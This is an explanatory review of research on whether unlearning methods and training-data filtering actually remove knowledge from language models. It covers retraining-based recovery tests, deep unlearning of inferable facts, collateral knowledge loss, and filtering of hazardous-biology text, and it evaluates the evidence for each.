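Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started by defining removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (It dates from 1948.) If unlearning has removed this fact, the model's parameters should be no different from what they would have been if the true year were 1949. Formally, let Y be the answer, θ the trained parameters and U(θ) the parameters after unlearning. Removal then means

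I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment:

1. Choose facts that are independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Train the unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts.
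4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Suppose a model has been made to unlearn the years of historical events. Retraining it on the years of 600 events gives it no information about when other events happened, but may undo a general tendency to get years wrong. If the model then gives the right years for the other events, that information must have already been in its parameters. An older kind of test retrained a model on the removed facts themselves and measured how quickly it recovered them. A fast recovery could mean either that the facts were still in the model or that it learned them again quickly.

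Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, including RMU. They took the facts from a list of twentieth-century events, from MMLU and from a cleaned-up version of WMDP. After retraining, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate as the original model given the same retraining. This held for every method that left the model's other knowledge mostly intact.

The 88% probably overestimates the share of facts the models kept, because the questions had four options and some correct answers were lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, for instance, the unlearned one would score about 70%. After correcting for guessing, the original would know about 73% of the facts and the unlearned model about 61%, so the unlearned model would have kept about 83% of what the original knew.

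Deeb and Roger also recovered most of the accuracy lost by the Zephyr-7B model that the Center for AI Safety had released after applying RMU. In another experiment, they applied RMU to Llama so strongly that its accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and they still recovered the years of historical events.

The test is useful only if it recovers facts the model still stores and doesn't produce facts the model never had. To check for false alarms, the researchers invented people with random birthdays and retrained a model that had never seen them on some of those birthdays. Its accuracy on the rest never rose above 31.2%, not far above guessing. To check for misses, they taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so they knew the birthdays were still stored. Unlearning lowered accuracy from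 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

The main exception was the invented birthdays when a model had learned them through fine-tuning. Two of the three unlearning methods seemed to remove these properly, with less than 35% of the original accuracy coming back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. Unlearning may therefore work better in tests on invented facts than it would on facts a model learned from its original training text.

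A high score after retraining is strong evidence that a model still stores the facts, but a low score is weaker evidence that they are gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining the model on some of the facts might not recover the others.

### How newer methods fare

The methods in that experiment are now old. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared six methods, including two from 2026, on three open models. They used general facts and facts from the Harry Potter books. They measured forgetting by the relative drop in accuracy,

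1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before)

and then ran three recovery tests, none of which gave the model any new information. The simplest samples an answer at random according to the model's probabilities, where an ordinary test would take the most probable one. The recovery rate is the share of apparently forgotten answers that return.

One of the 2026 methods, PALU, makes a model uncertain about the first few words of an answer it should forget. On Llama 3.1 8B, it produced 93.0% forgetting, and no recovery test brought back more than 12.9% of the answers, but the model's score on a set of reasoning problems fell by half. PALU was much less secure on Qwen3-14B, where 41 to 52% of direct answers returned.

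The other new method, Attention-Shifting, is meant to turn the model's attention away from the important words in a fact. On Qwen3-14B, 79 to 96% of the direct answers it had suppressed came back. RMU kept 99.2% of Llama's reasoning score but caused too little forgetting, and over half of the direct answers that did disappear returned in every test.

Qian and colleagues found no method that made models forget well, resisted recovery and preserved reasoning all at once. None of their recovery tests retrains the model on related facts, as Deeb and Roger's experiment does, so PALU's good result on Llama doesn't show how it would do in that experiment.

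### A family tree with one fact missing

Deeb and Roger had to choose facts that nobody could infer from one another. Most facts can be inferred from others, so a model that has truly erased a fact may still retain enough related information for someone to work it out.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with an invented family. A developer deletes the fact that Camila Flores has a child named Wyatt Ross, but the model still knows two others:

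- (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross)
- (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross)

Anyone who gets these two facts from the model can conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child. (In a real family Wyatt might be her stepson, but the study's rules ignore that possibility.) A large compositionality gap would therefore offer little protection, because a user can ask two easy questions and draw the conclusion without the model.

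Deep unlearning means removing enough facts that the target no longer follows from those that remain. In this example, the developer must delete the target and at least one of the two facts above, so there are two smallest sets of facts to delete.

Wu and colleagues score a method on two measures. One is called recall, though it has nothing to do with a model recalling a fact. It is the share of a smallest sufficient set that the method removed, using whichever set it came closest to removing in full:

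recall = max over sets S of |removed facts ∩ S| / |S|

The other measure, accuracy, is the share of all the remaining facts that the model keeps.

Suppose the model knows ten facts: the target, two facts that together imply it, and seven unrelated ones. To prevent the model from deducing the target, a method must delete the target and one of the two facts that imply it. A method that deletes only the target has 50% recall, even though a fact probe on the target would show complete success. A method that deletes the target, the marriage (one of the two facts that imply it) and one unrelated fact has 100% recall. It keeps seven of the eight facts it didn't need to delete, so its accuracy is 87.5%.

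To test this at a larger scale, the researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They fine-tuned four models on the facts and then tried to make them unlearn 55 relationships, one at a time, using four methods. Deleting one relationship so that it no longer followed from the others could require deleting more than ten facts.

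No method reached 80% on both measures. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less probable, came closest. With Llama 2 7B, its accuracy was 77% when recall reached 80%. Most of the damage was to facts close to the target, since the model kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Gradient ascent could still make the model fail on only the target fact with little loss elsewhere.

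Wu and colleagues tested the methods on fine-tuned facts. If Deeb and Roger are right that such facts are easier to remove, the methods would have even more trouble removing facts from original training.

### Evidence from related facts

Strict rules suit family trees, but most facts only make others more or less likely. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, built a test around this kind of evidence. They took 200 facts that a model knew, applied unlearning, and then asked the model about other people, places and things up to three steps away from each fact. The triples that it still affirmed formed a small knowledge graph, a network in which each link is a fact. A second language model saw only this graph and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly it pointed to the deleted fact. The effectiveness score is the average of

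(rating before − rating after) / (rating before)

so 1 means that the remaining facts no longer point to the deleted one at all.

One deleted fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer assigned high confidence to this fact, but it still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. The second language model inferred the deleted fact from these two statements.

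The inference is reasonable but far from certain, because a company can own a building that another firm designed. Such evidence may be enough to expose a private fact about a person, but it would be much less useful to a chemist who needs an exact temperature.

In most of the 40 combinations of model, method and training set-up, counting related facts lowered the effectiveness score by at least 20%. Some of the largest percentage drops mean little because the method had barely worked before related facts were counted. In one case the score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. Among runs that left at least 80% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged, the best run's score fell from 0.690 to 0.585, a moderate drop of about 15%.

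The ratings come from a language model. Wei and colleagues compared them with ratings by three PhD students on 50 of the facts, and the two sets agreed well. The language model sometimes missed inferences with several steps, while the students tended to miss connections in the biggest graphs.

### Indirect questions

Qian and colleagues examined whether indirect questions can recover an unlearned fact. They mention a model that could no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but could still name the continent his country is in. Their benchmark uses six kinds of indirect question. Some follow a chain of facts, as in that example. Others refer to a person by another name, apply a general rule to one case, or rule out some possible answers and ask for the one left.

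How well a method worked depended heavily on the kind of question. The task vectors method subtracts from the model the changes that learning the unwanted facts would cause. With Llama 3.1 8B, it produced 63.5% forgetting on chained questions but only 27.6% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. After unlearning with Attention-Shifting, Llama answered those backward questions more accurately than before.

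The recovery tests brought back a larger share of answers to indirect questions than to direct ones in 40 of the 54 combinations of model, method and test. Many of the differences were a few percentage points, but some were large. With PALU on Qwen3-32B, sampling brought back 30.3% of direct answers and 47.3% of indirect ones.

Qian and colleagues take this to mean that unlearning mostly blocks direct recall of a fact and leaves the connections around it intact. Some of the difference may also come from easier guessing. There are about 200 countries but only a handful of inhabited continents, so a model that has lost Cruise's nationality has a fair chance of guessing the right continent. Ruling out some answers also makes the remaining ones easier to guess.

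The results from GONE are mixed. Its forgetting score is 1 minus the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. With Llama 3 8B, negative preference optimization, which treats the unwanted answers as examples of bad responses, scored 0.635 on direct questions but only 0.406 on multi-hop questions, so the multi-hop questions drew out more of the unlearned information. With Mistral 7B, it scored above 0.99 on both. However, Mistral had answered the multi-hop questions poorly even before unlearning, so it had less information to leak.

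Reversed questions were a more consistent weakness. With Mistral, gradient ascent scored 0.985 on direct questions, where a higher score means more forgetting. When Dahal and colleagues asked for the same facts in reverse, it scored 0.322, slightly below the model's 0.364 before unlearning. The direct questions therefore suggested almost complete forgetting, although the model still answered the reversed ones as well as before. Dahal and colleagues' own method, which trains a model to keep neighbouring facts while it forgets the target, scored 1.000 on both direct and multi-hop questions with Llama but 0.725 on reversed ones.

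### The cost of removing the supporting facts

A developer could respond by deleting the related facts too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* with 100 facts about Harry Potter characters, on the open models Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B.

Ron and Ginny Weasley can be inferred to be siblings because Arthur is the father of both, or because Molly is the mother of both. These inferences rest on four facts, but deleting one about Arthur and one about Molly is enough to block both. The researchers choose which facts to delete with a minimum cut, a standard calculation that breaks every path through a network by removing the set of links with the lowest total weight. Each link is weighted by the model's confidence in that fact, so the method favors deleting facts in which the model has less confidence.

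The table shows results for Gemma with a version of negative preference optimization that also trains the model on facts it should keep. The forgetting score measures how much the paths to the deleted facts have weakened, and a score of 1 means every path is broken.

| Facts in the unlearning set | Forgetting | Answers about nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
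| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 19.6% | 66.2% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% | 74.4% |

Deleting everything that pointed to the targets broke almost all the paths, but it also changed four-fifths of the model's answers about nearby facts. With plain gradient ascent, Gemma's scores on both nearby facts and reasoning fell to zero. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage but left many paths open. Qwen was damaged less, and with gradient ascent its minimum cut scored 0.926, close to the 0.963 for full deletion.

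Even a perfect minimum cut has to delete true and harmless facts. To forget that Ron and Ginny are siblings, a model must also forget at least one of their links to Arthur and one to Molly. The method also protects only against the paths it finds. Forgetting became weaker as the researchers added targets, with the average score on Qwen falling from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because their search found fewer of the paths to the added facts.

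### Harmless knowledge that disappears unnoticed

Unlearning can also remove too much. The Center for AI Safety found in its own results that Zephyr-7B lost only 1.5 points on MMLU overall, but that its scores on the virology and computer security questions fell sharply. An average over many subjects hides such losses. In a test with 50 equally weighted subjects, a 25-point drop in each of two subjects would lower the overall score by only one point.

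A virology student or a network administrator would notice the difference. The Center suggested giving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals.

Some losses fall outside the subjects that standard tests cover. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for these "knowledge holes" by looking for questions outside the unwanted material that the original model answered well and the unlearned model answered badly. They wrote harmless questions around words from the harmful texts, so a text about mixing dangerous substances might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. They also trained another language model to write valid questions, on any topic, that the unlearned model would answer badly.

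A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually meant that the answer was incomplete or gibberish. Unlearned models got a 1 on 75.2% of the questions built from nearby words and on 98.7% of those from the trained question-writer. The 98.7% is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see a failure, because the question-writer was trained to find failures and the researchers kept its most successful questions. The 75.2% is more worrying, because the researchers wrote those questions without checking which ones the unlearned model would fail.

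The models had looked fine on the usual tests. Multiple-choice questions can miss this kind of damage because a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph may still pick the right answer. Ko and colleagues tried to repair the damage by training the models on the questions they had failed, but this caused new failures and made it harder to keep the harmful content out.

After Deeb and Roger's strongest use of RMU, Llama had lost much of the knowledge it was supposed to keep but still stored the facts it was supposed to lose. Unlearning can therefore destroy harmless knowledge and still leave the targeted facts in place, so a developer cannot assume that a badly damaged model has forgotten them.

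### Whether unlearning removes procedures

None of these studies tests whether unlearning removes a procedure. Deeb and Roger explain that their experiment can't, because it requires dividing what it tests into independent parts, so that teaching the model some of them doesn't help it with the rest. Practice on some coding problems helps with others, so a model that can write code again after this training might have newly learned how. They dropped the questions that test skills from their version of WMDP for this reason. Qian and colleagues likewise limit their benchmark to factual knowledge.

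A direct test would give the unlearned model a task. For example, after removing the seven facts about yeast, a tester could describe a bowl of flat dough and see whether the model still suggests checking the yeast in warm water. It might well do so if models learn facts and methods from different documents, as Ruis and colleagues' results suggest. Training a model to forget statements of fact could then leave the method intact.

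RMU could suppress a procedure along with the facts, because it disturbs the model's hidden states on all text about a topic, including instructions and troubleshooting advice. We can't tell from the fall in Zephyr-7B's WMDP score whether this happened, because the test didn't require the model to carry out or explain a whole procedure.

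## Whether filtering training data leaves a model without the ability

Developers can filter training data by removing the relevant text before training starts, rather than trying to make a trained model forget it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports the view that safety training often adds only a "wrapper" over abilities that the model keeps. Filtering should instead prevent the model from learning those abilities.

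Filtering also makes it easier to meet Deeb and Roger's standard for removal, that a model's parameters θ reveal nothing about a fact Y. Apart from random choices such as starting values, everything in the parameters comes from the training text D, so

I(θ; Y) ≤ I(D; Y)

If the filtered text contains no information about when the World Health Organization was founded, the parameters of a model trained only on that text can't contain any either, however the question is worded. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) therefore treats a model trained from scratch on text that provably excludes a concept as the ideal standard for methods that detect knowledge.

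It is hard to prove that filtering has left a model without an ability, because a filter can miss things. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned basic French from stray phrases in English documents. The remaining text may also imply a fact without stating it. Treutlein's model inferred that an unnamed city was Paris from its distances to other cities, so deleting every sentence that named the city would not have prevented this.

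### Training without the hazardous documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on hazardous biology. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents related to WMDP's biology questions. Their stronger filter dropped any document containing at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main training text and 9.36% from a more specialised final stage. In the final stage, a weaker filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them.

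The filtered models scored at chance on the cloze version of WMDP and showed no overall loss on general benchmarks. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version with fewer shortcuts. Badly worded questions can't easily explain the difference, because they would have hurt the unfiltered model too. But the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of hazardous biology. The team stopped training it once it reached about 50% on the original WMDP questions, far below what the strongest models now score.

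The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods.

Training on ordinary Wikipedia text is a better test of whether a model ever had the knowledge, because that text teaches little hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores didn't change after this training, but circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's hidden states on harmful text, soon stopped working.

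The experiment is too limited to support co-author Stephen Casper's statement, in a University of Oxford announcement, that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. It measured answers to WMDP questions, and the 300 million tokens used for retraining are only about 0.06% of the tokens the models had already been trained on. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily run it for longer, and they suspect that finding good text would be harder.

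A failed side experiment is a reason for caution about WMDP scores. The team had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false content, then trained models on them. This often raised the filtered models' scores, although false documents shouldn't teach true answers. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit cues in the questions. A rise in score after retraining on real papers could have the same cause.

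### With the answer in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, but models with circuit breaking still did badly.

A model trained on filtered data lacks the facts but can use them if someone supplies them. Circuit breaking stops a model from using the facts, though they may still be in its parameters. Both models score low on a closed-book fact probe, so the probe can't distinguish them. No model resisted an attack that combined retraining with the abstracts.

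The open-book questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a model could pass by finding the right sentence. Passing is therefore limited evidence that a model could do something much harder, such as reading a laboratory manual and working out why a culture died.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model search tools could also search without it, so the model may add little. The study of novices at computers gives some reason to doubt that, since models greatly improved the scores of people who already had the internet. But as far as we know, nobody had filtered those models' training data as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues filtered theirs, and the models' help may have come from stored knowledge.

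### Filtering single tokens

A web page about greenhouse farming may contain one sentence on salmonella, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole page. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens. They either left the unwanted tokens in the input without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology.

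They measured the result in three ways. The first was loss, the model's average error in predicting each token of a text:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The largest model trained with placeholders did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew.

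The second measure was a multiple-choice test, given only to the 1.8-billion-parameter models. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. For the third measure, these models wrote free answers to common health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering made the answers roughly ten to twenty times less correct. One model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

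The free-form answers are the best evidence in any of these studies that a filtered model would give poor advice, because they don't depend on picking a letter or matching a set phrase. But the answers also became three or four times less coherent and relevant. A model that was never trained to write medical words may produce nonsense even when it has learned something useful, so a low mark from the judge could reflect either missing knowledge or incoherent writing.

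Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds tokens about medicine, while a developer wants to remove the tokens that make a model better at medicine. Some of those may not mention medicine at all, which fits with Ruis and colleagues' finding that models learn methods from documents that don't contain the answers.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

A filter also depends on good labels. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) train a model on all the text but direct what it learns about one topic into a small set of parameters, which they later set to zero. Text labelled as biology changes only those parameters. During training on text labelled as safe, those parameters are turned off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change all the parameters.

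The chosen parameters tend to absorb unlabelled text on the same topic as well. The researchers tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) left unlabelled. After they deleted the chosen parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network.

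They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to get back to an ordinary model's loss, as many as a strictly filtered model needed. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million.

The inequality above gives no guarantee here, because the training text included the biology. The only evidence that the ability is absent comes from measurements of loss. Shilov and colleagues say that loss may not reflect performance on real tasks and that their models were too small for tests like WMDP. They also expect the method, like filtering, to be weak when someone puts the information in the prompt.

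Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took a similar approach with models of up to 5 billion parameters. They gave each model a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. At every size, a model with a module removed closely matched one trained on text that had been filtered to exclude that subject. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with scale, though the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

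When only half of the training text was labelled, the modules did much better than filtering. After the modules were removed, an 800-million-parameter model predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. These results also measure prediction loss, and nobody has tested how well the separation lasts when a developer turns such a model into a chat assistant.

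*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using this family of methods to remove unwanted behaviour from models with up to 32 billion parameters, after the models had finished their general training. These results don't show whether knowledge would stay confined in models of that size.

### What a loss can hide

Loss counts every token equally, including the many that carry no facts. Suppose a medical passage has 100 tokens and only five depend on a particular fact. A model that has learned the fact gives each of those five tokens a probability of 90%, and a model that hasn't gives each of them 1%. If both models give each of the other 95 tokens 50%, the second can still match the first one's loss by raising that 50% to about 63%, which it might do just by learning how doctors write.

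This may explain a surprising result in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which filtered medical documents from the training text of models with up to about 1 billion parameters, then retrained the models on medical papers. The largest filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on such papers after 0.10 million tokens, about 1/3,000 of the amount that O'Brien's models withstood. That is too little text to contain much medical knowledge. The two results don't contradict each other, because *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical prose, while O'Brien's study measured how well it answers questions about hazardous biology.

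Glarou and Jaggi also tried adding suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table compares their largest models with a model trained on unfiltered data. The middle column shows how much worse each model was at predicting the correct answers to medical questions.

| Method | Rise in loss on medical answers | Medical tokens needed to recover |
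|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The model treated with RMU appeared to have the least knowledge before retraining, but it regained that knowledge almost as fast as the model with document filtering alone. Testing what a model can answer before retraining is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could restore the knowledge.

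Slow recovery doesn't prove absence either. Recovery was about 20 times slower after suppression than after filtering alone, even though the suppressed model had processed some of the medical documents and the filtered one hadn't. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the suppressed model holds less medical knowledge or just organises it differently. Their result does support the claim that the suppressed model is harder to retrain, which is what matters to someone releasing its parameters.

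### What developers have found

Developers have reported less encouraging results, in much less detail. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Filtering reduced the model's accuracy above random guessing by 33% on a test of harmful capabilities. If guessing scores 25%, for example, a model that would have scored 55% would score 45% instead. Because the filtered model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, the result supports the claim that filtering reduced the model's knowledge, but not that it left the model without any.

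In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company doesn't rely on filtering training data to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most directly relevant text had a fairly small effect, and removing enough to make a difference would probably have left the model knowing much less ordinary biology and chemistry. Wei also expects filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. This is useful evidence from a company that trains much larger models, but Wei gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem is with filtering in general and how much is with the filters Anthropic tried.

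OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weights model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues published their study that year, they knew of no developer that had described its filtering methods, how much text it removed or what effect this had. More recently, a commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a forum page by the study's lead author, wrote that the Chinese developer Moonshot had reported filtering data for one of its Kimi models. The commenter thought the results on Moonshot's private benchmarks looked weak.

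### Procedures and inference

None of these experiments asked a filtered model to carry out a procedure with several steps, or to work out why a procedure had failed. Some WMDP questions touch on laboratory problems, and Rathi and Radford's exam questions include clinical ones, but each has a single short answer. If a model gets one wrong, we can't tell whether it lacked a fact or couldn't reason from the facts it had.

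Filtering out a topic has the advantage over unlearning a list of facts that it also removes instructions and troubleshooting advice. If a developer removed every document about bread, the model would lose the recipes as well as the seven facts about yeast. But the training data would still include chemistry and brewing texts that cover fermentation, and many other documents from which the model could learn to test one possible cause at a time. A capable model might work out from these that very hot milk had killed the yeast.

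Nobody has tested whether filtered models can make this kind of inference in a hazardous subject. O'Brien's models kept their general biology knowledge, but they had no chat training and answered without step-by-step reasoning. Much stronger models can combine several facts without writing out intermediate steps, and can combine more when they reason first. Filtering has tended to work better on larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few more supplied in the prompt.

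O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could give the filtered and unfiltered models the same manual and the same failed experiment to troubleshoot. If both did equally well, filtering would have withheld only the facts in the manual. But at 6.9 billion parameters both would probably fail, so the comparison would need a much larger pair of models, which only a few companies can afford to train.
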